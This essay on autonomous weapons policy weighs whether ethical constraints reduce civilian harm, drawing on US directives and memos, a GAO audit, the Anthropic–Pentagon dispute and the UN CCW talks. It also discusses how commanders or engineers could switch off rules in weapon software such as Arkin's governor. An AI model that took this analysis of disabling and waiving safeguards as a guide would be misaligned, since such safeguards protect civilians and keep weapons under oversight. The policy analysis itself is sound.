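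But blame can also disappear. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft, and Horowitz notes that no one had to answer personally for the malfunction. Either outcome would disappoint Riesen, who hopes that blame will move from young soldiers to the companies and governments behind a war. *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022) used a survey experiment to measure whom Americans blamed when strikes by weapons with different degrees of autonomy killed civilians. Public opinion is only a rough guide to how a court martial would rule, and an even rougher one to how the operator feels.

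Some evidence on that last point comes from military personnel. Horowitz cites research which found that drone pilots, thousands of miles from their targets, suffer post-traumatic stress at rates similar to those of pilots in the cockpit. His essay also describes a fear that, with autonomous weapons, leaders and soldiers will stop feeling responsible because they cannot see how the machine decides. The pilots' distress neither confirms nor refutes this fear, because they saw their targets and fired the missiles themselves. Post-traumatic stress also differs from guilt, since a person can be traumatised by a death without feeling to blame for it.

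### How many more strikes would cancel the gain

Deaths from extra strikes can offset the lives that a constraint saves in each strike. The more lives the constraint saves per strike, the more extra strikes this takes. The figures that follow are illustrative.

If an air force carries out 100 strikes a year and each kills five civilians on average, 500 die. With a constraint that cuts the deaths per strike by 40 per cent, to three, it would take about 167 strikes to kill as many, an increase of about 67 per cent. The break-even point rises steeply as the constraint improves:

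| Cut in deaths per strike | Increase in strikes that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 80% | 400% |

A weak constraint is thus more likely to do net harm. If it saves one life in ten, a small increase in the number of strikes cancels the benefit, whereas a constraint that saves four lives in five would do net harm only if it led to more than five times as many strikes. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against software that impresses people but saves few lives.

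But only strikes that happen because of the constraint count against it. Suppose the air force carried out 100 strikes last year, killing 500 civilians, and cheap drones would have raised that to 180 strikes and 900 deaths this year without the constraint. With the constraint, ministers feel reassured and approve 200 strikes, which kill 600. Deaths have risen by 100 since last year, but the constraint has saved 300 people. Now suppose that ministers would have refused to buy the drones without the constraint and stayed at 100 strikes. The air force's records would still show 200 strikes and 600 deaths, but the constraint would have added 100 deaths.

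The extra strikes may also replace something worse. If 30 of the 200 replace artillery attacks that would have killed five civilians each, that avoids 150 deaths, and the net increase in deaths in the last example becomes a net decrease of 50.

There is no good estimate of how many additional strikes a constraint leads to. Lin and colleagues list among the worries about robots that they could make a country more willing to go to war, since fewer of its own soldiers would be at risk, but they offer no data. Walsh, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, used a series of survey experiments to test whether armed drones make Americans more willing to support the use of force, and reports "important but nuanced effects". Survey answers are only indirect evidence about decisions to attack.

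The American drone campaigns are a rough test. By most counts the United States carried out about 50 drone strikes in Pakistan under George W. Bush and several hundred under Barack Obama. It would hardly have sent that many piloted aircraft or commando raids into a country it was not at war with, so a weapon that risked no American lives probably increased the number of attacks. But the drones had no ethical governor, and they were attractive because their crews were safe.

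The history of limits on US strikes fits poorly with the critics' theory that constraints encourage killing by reassuring people. In 2013 Obama announced that strikes outside war zones would require near-certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured. Strikes in Pakistan, which had been falling since 2010, continued to fall. In 2017 the Trump administration exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from the stricter rules, and strikes in both countries rose sharply. If reassurance had been driving the campaign, strikes should have risen under the stricter standard and fallen after the exemptions. Both presidents had other reasons for their decisions, and Obama's limit may have made it easier for Americans to accept a campaign that never quite ended. But the rules' direct effect on the number of strikes seems to have outweighed the effect of any reassurance they gave.

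## Whether constraints hold when they become costly

Obama's near-certainty standard for drone strikes was only a presidential policy, so in 2017 the next president could exempt parts of Yemen and Somalia from it. Other constraints carry the same risk, because an owner may drop a rule once it becomes inconvenient.

How long a rule lasts matters most if people agreed to the weapon because of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an army's present methods kill 50 civilians a year, while drones would kill 30 a year with the rule and 70 without it. Parliament, reassured by the rule, buys drones to use for ten years. If the rule lasts all ten years, 300 civilians die instead of 500. If the army drops it after *n* years, the total is 30*n* + 70(10 − *n*), or 700 − 40*n*, which is below 500 only if *n* is more than five. If the army dropped the rule after two years, 620 civilians would die,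 120 more than if parliament had never bought the drones.

The United States is the best-documented case. It has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and since January 2026 its leaders have openly tried to deploy military AI faster.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Both the original, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the later version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up the original's ambiguities.

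An officer could arguably satisfy the clause by judging a whole mission in advance, without approving each shot. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

What it does require is two senior reviews. Before formal development, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research. At the first review they have to verify seven things, including these:

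- The weapon completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it stops or asks an operator for instructions.
- The design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets.
- The developers have plans to test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who interferes with it.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters would have needed both approvals because they chose their own targets from a category. No operator could reach them, so they could have met the first condition on this list only if their software stopped them at the edge of the intended area.

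Some weapons do not need the senior reviews. Supervised guns that defend ships and bases are exempt if they fire only at objects such as missiles. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA either, although the agency has played an active part in drone strikes abroad.

The directive also lets any of four senior officials ask the deputy defence secretary to waive its senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The clause sets no time limit and does not require anyone to tell Congress. The waiver covers only those reviews, so developers must still test the weapon, get a legal review and allow for human judgement.

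It is unclear whether any weapon has ever failed a review. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive. The process may have discouraged engineers from proposing reckless weapons, or it may have approved everything that reached it, and outsiders cannot tell which. The people who know have reasons to keep it secret, since a list of rejected weapons would interest an enemy.

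### Memos that advise and memos that order

In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five principles for military AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable", the most concrete of these, means having "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principles began as a memo, but the 2023 directive made them a condition of the senior reviews, so officials are supposed to reject an autonomous weapon whose designers ignored them.

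Another memo, in May 2021, set out six tenets of "responsible AI". They stress oversight, verification, cooperation with allies and "real-time monitoring", according to KJZZ's NPR report, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The tenets are mostly advisory. Alissa Czyz directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. She told NPR that the Defense Department had signalled that people should implement the tenets, but "it's not a department instruction".

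On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a strategy for an "AI-first" military, published by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also ordered them to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

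So we can't reliably tell how much force a text has from its form. Hegseth's strategy was a memo too, but he set deadlines and performance figures for what he wanted and made officials responsible for it. The Pentagon's AI office had to report each month on how fast its leading projects were moving. The council that was supposed to coordinate responsible AI had no charter or fixed meeting schedule.

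Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is one such requirement, so the board might claim the power to waive its weapon reviews, even though the directive reserves that decision for the deputy secretary. Hegseth's list of potential "blockers" includes testing and certification.

President Trump went further on 5 June by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

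Software has changed a great deal since January 2023, and an annual review of the rules could tighten them as well as loosen them. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a former marine, feared that haste would weaken them. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, he warned that poorly reviewed weapons could kill American troops and allies as well as civilians, and that an enemy might deliberately trigger such an accident so that a host country would expel American forces. These risks give an army a selfish reason to keep weapons reviews, which may last longer than a moral one. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

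The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Operative wording or demand | Force | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles, 2020 | Systems must be "governable", among other things | Binding on weapons that use AI, through Directive 3000.09 | The defence secretary |
| Responsible-AI tenets, 2021 | "Real-time monitoring", oversight, verification | Mostly advisory | In practice, the people running a project |
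| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Binding inside the Defense Department | The deputy secretary can waive the reviews, and the department can rewrite the whole text |
| "AI-first" memo, January 2026 | "Any lawful use" | Orders to officials, with deadlines | The defence secretary |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Update the directive within 90 days | Binding on the officials it addresses | The president |

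None of these texts is a law passed by Congress. A law would be harder to remove, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. During 2026, members of Congress tried to turn parts of the directive into law. One defence bill would make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill refers to human judgement without explaining what that involves. A House committee's version would extend the directive to software that helps plan missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such a rule might have covered Maven, the planning system that recommended the school in Minab as a target.

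### A command built for speed

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star general or admiral, to supply robotic weapons to the whole military. He complained that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He had a serious reason to hurry, because an army that buys drones slowly could lose soldiers and wars. By one estimate, drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

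A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planning memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work. The planners intended to consult Congress by the end of 2026. If no legislation followed, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Even a statutory requirement may therefore slow officials down less than it seems to, if they can use existing powers to set up much of the same organisation.

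The new command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Promotions and budgets tend to follow the goals an organisation measures, and here those are speed, numbers and cost. The planners may well intend to obey every rule on civilian harm, though, and a mission statement is too short to list them all.

An order on weapons that shoot down drones, which Hegseth signed two days before his announcement, shows how officials can put pressure on constraints without repealing them. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The Pentagon said the order left the rules on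 using these weapons unchanged.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop, as happened at Minab. It is easier to defend here, because the targets are drones and people may be killed at an undefended base while its lawyers deliberate. Extending the same procedure to weapons that hunt people or vehicles would be much more dangerous, because a lawyer with doubts and nine days left would know that only a refusal had to be explained.

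### What the auditors found

In October 2026 the GAO published a study of whether the Pentagon followed its own advice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. The auditors picked 10 projects, including some that recognise targets automatically, and surveyed one official about each. KJZZ gives the main results:

- Four of the 10 officials said that the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
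- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.
- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- The division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the four officials said *no* requirements matched the tenets, which is stronger than KJZZ's wording. A team could test its software well without a requirement that mentions the tenets. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. We can't infer from ten selected projects what share of all 378 have the same problem. A careful team should find risks, so the six reports of risks may be a good sign.

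In 2022 the Pentagon listed 64 tasks needed to put responsible AI into practice, and 29 remained incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The coordinating council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because, officials said, they were busy with other work, including guidance for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department said they had run into problems during that gap that more cooperation could have eased.

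ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* confirms that the Pentagon agreed with both of the GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. But Pentagon officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, and by 22 October the Pentagon had carried out neither recommendation.

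The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office and more than a year before his January memo, so the pressure of 2026 cannot explain why this part of the system lapsed. It lapsed because nobody with enough authority insisted on it. A constraint can become costly simply because it needs ten full-time staff and the department would rather spend the money elsewhere.

The GAO report also contains some of the best evidence that ethical rules help weapons gain acceptance. Arkin's critics had to guess why anyone would fund a governor, but the Pentagon has said openly that responsible AI is supposed to build trust, overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speed up adoption. The auditors largely share this aim and want the rules so that troops can adopt AI "quickly and confidently".

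There is nothing dishonest about that. A pilot is right to trust an aircraft more after engineers have tested it, but her trust is unjustified if they skipped the tests. When a department keeps the word "responsible" but leaves seven of ten posts empty, its troops may become more confident without their software becoming any safer, which is what Fleischman and Schwarz fear.

### Who holds the switch

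An ethical rule coded into a weapon can survive staff cuts and does not depend on a council continuing to meet, so defenders of coded ethics might argue that software avoids these problems. However, the weapon's owner can still decide to remove the rule.

In Arkin's governor, each rule has a status field that switches it on or off. Changing a rule drawn from the laws of war requires permission from two people, and two people can also override the governor to make the robot fire. Requiring two people is good protection against one angry or careless person, but little protection against an order from above, because both may answer to the same commander.

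Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap. Designers have to include anti-tamper mechanisms, but these are meant to stop interference by "unauthorized parties", and a general who wants to remove a rule is authorised. Testers must also show that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly, so that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but it also lets engineers remove an ethical constraint, such as a rule protecting hospitals, just as quickly.

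One clause could help by requiring another senior review if the Pentagon changes an approved weapon's algorithms beyond what officials approved. Deleting the whole governor would probably count, but switching one rule from "on" to "off" might not, because the algorithm that reads that setting would stay the same. The drafters could close this gap by stating that disabling any rule on protected people or places requires a new review.

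A stronger design would give one of the keys to somebody outside the chain of command, such as an inspector who reports to Congress. The weapon would not start unless the inspector had digitally signed its rules. An army that owned the hardware could still replace the whole program, but it would have to do so deliberately, with engineers who knew what they were removing. The inspector might also be slow to sign an urgent correction, and in wartime a general would probably decide whether the safeguard was worth a week's delay.

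Ethical constraints are harder to remove from soldiers than from robots. A commander who wants a company to fire on a hospital has to give the order to dozens of people, and some may refuse or later testify. One technician could remove the constraints from a thousand drones overnight by changing a setting. Kelman's studies of obedience suggest that we shouldn't expect too much resistance from soldiers, but even a few who object can delay a crime or expose it.

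### When the supplier sets the limit

A limit set by the company that supplies the software, rather than by the army that uses it, can also be abandoned. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles promising not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

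The pledge therefore lasted almost seven years, and for part of that time it cost Google business. But it constrained only Google. Other companies took over the work on Maven, including Palantir with its Maven Smart System, and the programme grew much larger after Google left.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was a harder test. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It would not allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave it until 27 February 2026 to accept any lawful use.

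Dario Amodei, its chief executive, publicly refused the day before the deadline. His main argument on weapons was that today's AI is not reliable enough to choose targets alone and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to help with research to make them more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the Pentagon did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement or for illegal surveillance, but that no company could dictate how the military made operational decisions.

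Both sides had a point. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander should not discover in the middle of a battle that a supplier disapproves of his plan. But an engineer who knows that a product will fail at a task is right to refuse to sell it for that purpose. If the Pentagon really had no plans for such weapons, Anthropic's limit would not have hindered it at the time, so the dispute was mostly about who would decide on their use later.

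On 27 February Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions coercive and unprecedented.

Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither gave a supplier the right to keep the Pentagon as a customer on terms the Pentagon rejected.

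Anthropic kept its limit through all this, at considerable cost, which counts against the view that companies adopt ethical rules only for show. It is less clear that the limit protected anyone, because the Pentagon could buy from other companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. It said its models would not direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and that the contract fixed those policies as they then stood, so a later rewrite of Directive 3000.09 would not loosen it. But the 2023 directive did not require a person to approve each attack, so OpenAI's limit was weaker than Anthropic's from the start.

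The president's June order makes refusing riskier for the next company. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the order directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct that is inconsistent with policies" in the order. A small supplier with one large customer would find that risk hard to take.

Yet officials' efforts to remove these limits count against the critics' claim that company policies merely make military AI look respectable. If that were all the policies did, the Pentagon would have good reason to keep them. Hegseth wanted models without them because he expected them to get in the way, which suggests that they could have restrained something.

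### Limits that changed a weapon

Some American rules have changed what the military built or bought, though it can be hard to tell whether a weapon changed or only its paperwork. In 2019 the US Army asked companies for help with ATLAS, software intended to let tank crews find and hit targets at least three times faster. After headlines about robot tanks, the Army revised the notice to say that Directive 3000.09 still applied. The directive had applied all along, so the revision is not evidence that anyone changed the software, though it may have reassured readers.

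Cluster munitions are a better example, although they are not autonomous weapons. They scatter small bombs, called bomblets, over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians for years. In 2008 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, signed a policy requiring American forces to use, after 2018, only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. One of the Army's guided rockets carried 404 bomblets. If 5 per cent failed, each rocket would leave about 20 live bomblets, whereas the new limit would allow about four.

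The Army responded by developing a different warhead for the rocket. It bursts above the target and throws out tungsten fragments, leaving no bomblets that could explode later. The Pentagon bought it in large numbers. So a written limit with a deadline ten years away led engineers to replace a dangerous weapon with a safer one.

The limit on the old stocks fared much worse. In November 2017, about a year before the limit was due to take effect, the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, cancelled the deadline because the military did not yet have enough replacements. Commanders could go on using the old munitions. Congress had separately restricted exports of munitions that left more than 1 per cent unexploded. In 2023 President Biden used a waiver to send such shells to Ukraine, which was running out of ordinary ones.

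The new warhead lasted longer than the policy that had produced it. By 2017 the Army had paid for the design and factories were making it, and a new memo could not turn the tungsten warheads back into bomblets. A rule in governor software lacks that protection, because an army could remove it from every drone with one update and restore it before inspectors arrived.

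## Whether constraints take the place of a ban or prepare one

A treaty against autonomous weapons would be harder to drop than a defence secretary's memo or a line of governor code. Some critics think ethical constraints make such a treaty less likely. Human Rights Watch opposes voluntary rules in *Killer Robots* (2021) because they "would pave the way for the widespread development and use" of these weapons. Howard and others reply that the major powers will never accept a ban, so rules are the only protection. A more hopeful reply is that states that agree on rules now may turn them into a treaty later.

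Whether rules do more good than harm depends on whether they delay a ban, and by how long. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban would come in ten years and then save 300 civilians a year, while rules adopted now would save 100 a year until it came. The rules save 1,000 people in the first ten years. If they also delay the ban, 200 fewer people are saved in each year of the delay, because the rules save 100 where the ban would have saved 300. The rules then do more good than harm only if the delay is shorter than five years. If no ban was ever coming, the rules save lives without doing any harm.

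### Arkin's moratorium

Ronald Arkin wants a moratorium rather than a ban. He supported the pause that Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, proposed in 2013. Under Arkin's version, states would not use autonomous weapons until researchers had shown that the weapons could reduce civilian deaths. He would accept a ban if that proved impossible.

The founders of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control want to go further. Noel Sharkey, Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro, all critics of ethical software, set up the committee in September 2009 with the physicist Jürgen Altmann. They called for urgent arms control talks that would consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems, arguing that machines "should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

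Asaro argues that killing in war is legitimate only if an informed person, with time to think, has considered the lives at stake. A robot with a perfect record would still fail this condition, so no test result could justify lifting a ban. He would spend the research money on helping people make better decisions. He also wants a clear line because he expects that armies would otherwise automate one step after another.

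Under Arkin's moratorium, armies would probably run the tests themselves and keep the results secret, and those most eager to use the weapons would be the first to announce a pass. Research would also continue during the moratorium, so the weapons would be ready the day it ended. But Asaro's ban would lead to more deaths if robots did kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

States have not adopted a moratorium since Heyns proposed one, although it ought to be easier to agree on than a ban, because a government can sign it without deciding whether a robot may ever kill.

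### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

The main proposal today is to ban only some autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit those that target people or people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people.

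Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters, which hunted soldiers while nobody could intervene, would be illegal under either version. A ship's anti-missile gun would remain legal. The Harpy, which attacks radars, might also remain legal, but regulators could confine it to areas without schools and limit how long it may search.

The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia is a harder case. If its software was searching for propane tanks, the drone did not target people, although it killed three. A prohibition would cover it only if negotiators decided that its users had too little control over it or could not predict its effects well enough.

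Under this proposal, one treaty would contain both constraints and a ban. Its limits on where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what kind of target would be much like the rules in Arkin's governor, except that other countries could complain if an army switched them off.

The disagreement is then about which weapons the prohibition covers. A government could accept a ban limited to weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, which those laws already forbid it to use. Suppose a drone reliably recognised enemy uniforms and fired only at people wearing them. The campaigners would ban it because it targets people, while the narrower ban would permit it. The narrower ban could still be useful, because states would have to agree on which weapons cannot comply. But it would not settle Sparrow and Asaro's objection to accurate weapons.

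### What counts as human control

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It was meant to express what almost everyone wanted, and its vagueness helped it spread. But if an officer gives a drone a category of target and an area to search, she may say she controls it, while a critic may say she gave up control at launch.

Asaro argues that having a person in the process is necessary but not enough. Someone who has to confirm a stream of targets without the time or information to judge them may do no better than a machine. The Israeli officers who described rushing through Lavender's targets would have met a standard that required only human approval.

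A numerical standard would restrict automation much more. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each proposes a target every ten minutes. She has 30 seconds for each decision. A rule that gave her at least two minutes would limit her to five drones, and the army would have to train more operators or launch fewer drones. A requirement for "human control" can therefore allow her to supervise all 20 drones or only a few, depending on the details negotiators add.

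So far they have written little this precise. In September 2025 delegates were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later they agreed that the laws of war require control and human judgement. Italy's delegate said people could exercise these "directly or indirectly". That wording does not rule out the officer's claim.

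The experts' text also requires that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. An earlier draft tried to ensure that they did understand. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, changed the wording because understanding is hard to guarantee. His change is reasonable, but an army could satisfy the new wording with a clear manual that its operators never read.

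### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts adopted their text by consensus in September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirms that the laws of war apply and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Russia and the United States weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability or reliability. It also drops references to design and development, the stages at which engineers would have to build in most constraints.

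A voluntary text can endanger the law it is meant to support. The chair removed one paragraph because some delegations refused the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had. If a new document merely advises an army to do something it already must do, the army's lawyers could argue that the duty is optional.

The text then went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which meets every five years. Delegates agreed in Geneva early on 21 November to continue for two more years. Official documents from the United Nations (2022) and the United Nations (2025) give the two earlier mandates, and news reports describe the new one:

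| Decided | What the experts were to do |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| November 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by 2028 and make recommendations on its legal nature |

The 2021 mandate already included the word "elaborate", but only in reference to "possible measures". The experts now have to produce an actual instrument, which is real but slow progress. According to Anews, they may recommend a binding protocol or something weaker. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

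Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners had asked for a protocol within a year. By September, 70 of the CCW's 128 parties were ready to negotiate, enough to win a majority vote. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block negotiations.

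Panama doubted the value of more discussion and proposed limiting the meetings to five days if the mandate stayed much the same. At a preparatory meeting, the United States asked for more sessions and expert subgroups, arguing that any instrument would need more detailed legal and technical work. Complicated weapons do take time to regulate, but a government that wanted to delay a treaty could make the same request.

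Accounts of which countries resisted agree on the main ones, but they come largely from campaigners and the press. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, and some accused Russia of obstructing the November talks. The Swiss broadcaster RTS also reported that both countries opposed binding rules. Thöni did not name the delegations that had rejected the word "negotiate".

### Using restraint as an argument against a treaty

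Governments have cited the weapons' benefits when opposing a ban. In a 2018 working paper for the CCW, the United States described ways autonomy could spare civilians and urged states to encourage such innovation instead of stigmatising or banning it. In 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct. Its delegation said this would help clarify what international law requires and promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

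Russia made the argument more bluntly in September 2026, two months after Russian drones attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw no convincing case for "any preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". The delegate cited the "big advantages" of autonomous weapons in reducing harm under humanitarian law, and said that each state should choose its own form of human control.

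India warned against stigmatising new technology and suggested that states use the talks to compare how they apply existing principles. Such comparisons could improve practice, since one army may copy another's good safeguard. They would also let a government report on its own conduct without accepting a rule that others could enforce.

Critics are right that governments can use the promise of humane weapons to argue against a treaty. It is much less clear that these governments would sign one without that argument. Russia invests heavily in such weapons and has long avoided committing itself in advance. In 2026 the United States and China also declined to sign an international declaration on military AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. If either had wanted a harmless substitute for a treaty, it would have had good reason to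 sign.

Fear of the enemy explains the refusals at least as well. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma". Suppose each of two rivals scores 3 if both restrict their weapons and 2 if neither does. If only one does, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. Each does better without restrictions whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A treaty can help if inspectors catch enough cheating to bring the expected score from cheating below 3, but one country's own ethical rules do not change the other's incentives.

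Voluntary principles have not stopped other states from wanting a treaty either. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries in favour of new law in December 2021, two years after the CCW adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles. By the middle of the 2026 conference there were 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two groups may count slightly differently, but that would not explain such a large increase.

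The principles may even have helped, since India's delegate said the elements agreed in 2026 build on them and make them more concrete. But it took seven years to get from one non-binding text to another, and delegations removed some of the most demanding language on the way.

### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

The CCW has produced a ban before, within weeks of a national constraint. In September 1995 the American defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited his forces from using lasers designed to blind people permanently, and backed negotiations on an international rule. The next month, CCW members adopted a protocol banning such lasers before any army had used them widely. Talks had already begun, but Perry's decision removed American opposition.

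The protocol also requires precautions with other lasers, such as those that measure the distance to a target, so it combines a ban with restrictions, as the proposal for autonomous weapons does. But armies gave up little, because a weapon that only blinds people has few uses. Autonomy has many more, such as overcoming radio jamming and letting one operator launch dozens of drones.

Landmines are a closer match, since a mine also kills without anyone approving the particular attack. In May 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 10 per cent could fail to do so. They also needed a backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days.

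Campaigners thought this far too weak. Five months later Canada invited governments to write a complete ban outside the CCW, which they signed in Ottawa in December 1997. Disappointment with the constraint helped produce the ban. The United States stayed out, partly because it wanted to keep self-destructing mines for mixed minefields. The technical safeguard thus gave one major power a reason to refuse a treaty that most other states accepted.

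Something similar happened with cluster munitions. More than 100 countries agreed on the text of a ban in May 2008. Weeks later Robert Gates signed an American policy that limited unexploded bomblets instead of banning the weapons. In 2011 the United States supported a weaker CCW protocol, which would have prohibited only munitions made before 1980. Dozens of countries rejected it because it would have approved newer ones. Their refusal protected the stricter standard, but the large powers outside the ban kept old munitions that the protocol would have made illegal. Rejecting a weak rule on autonomous weapons would carry the same risk, that countries outside a ban keep weapons the weak rule would have prohibited.

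After the CCW talks failed in 2021, campaigners expected governments to take this outside route again. A spokeswoman for Stop Killer Robots thought countries such as Austria and New Zealand would start, according to Adevărul's *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU*. Five years later, both were still proposing negotiations inside the CCW. South Africa and South Korea want to keep the talks there because the major military powers take part. Governments could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in one of its committees calling for an instrument, though it is far easier for a government to vote for a resolution than to give up a weapon.

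A treaty without Russia or the United States would not bind the armies furthest ahead. It could still affect them, as the Ottawa treaty did by making anti-personnel mines disreputable and nearly ending the legal trade in them. But the minicomputers in the Russian drones are cheap and have many civilian uses, so exporters could not cut off the supply as they did with mines.

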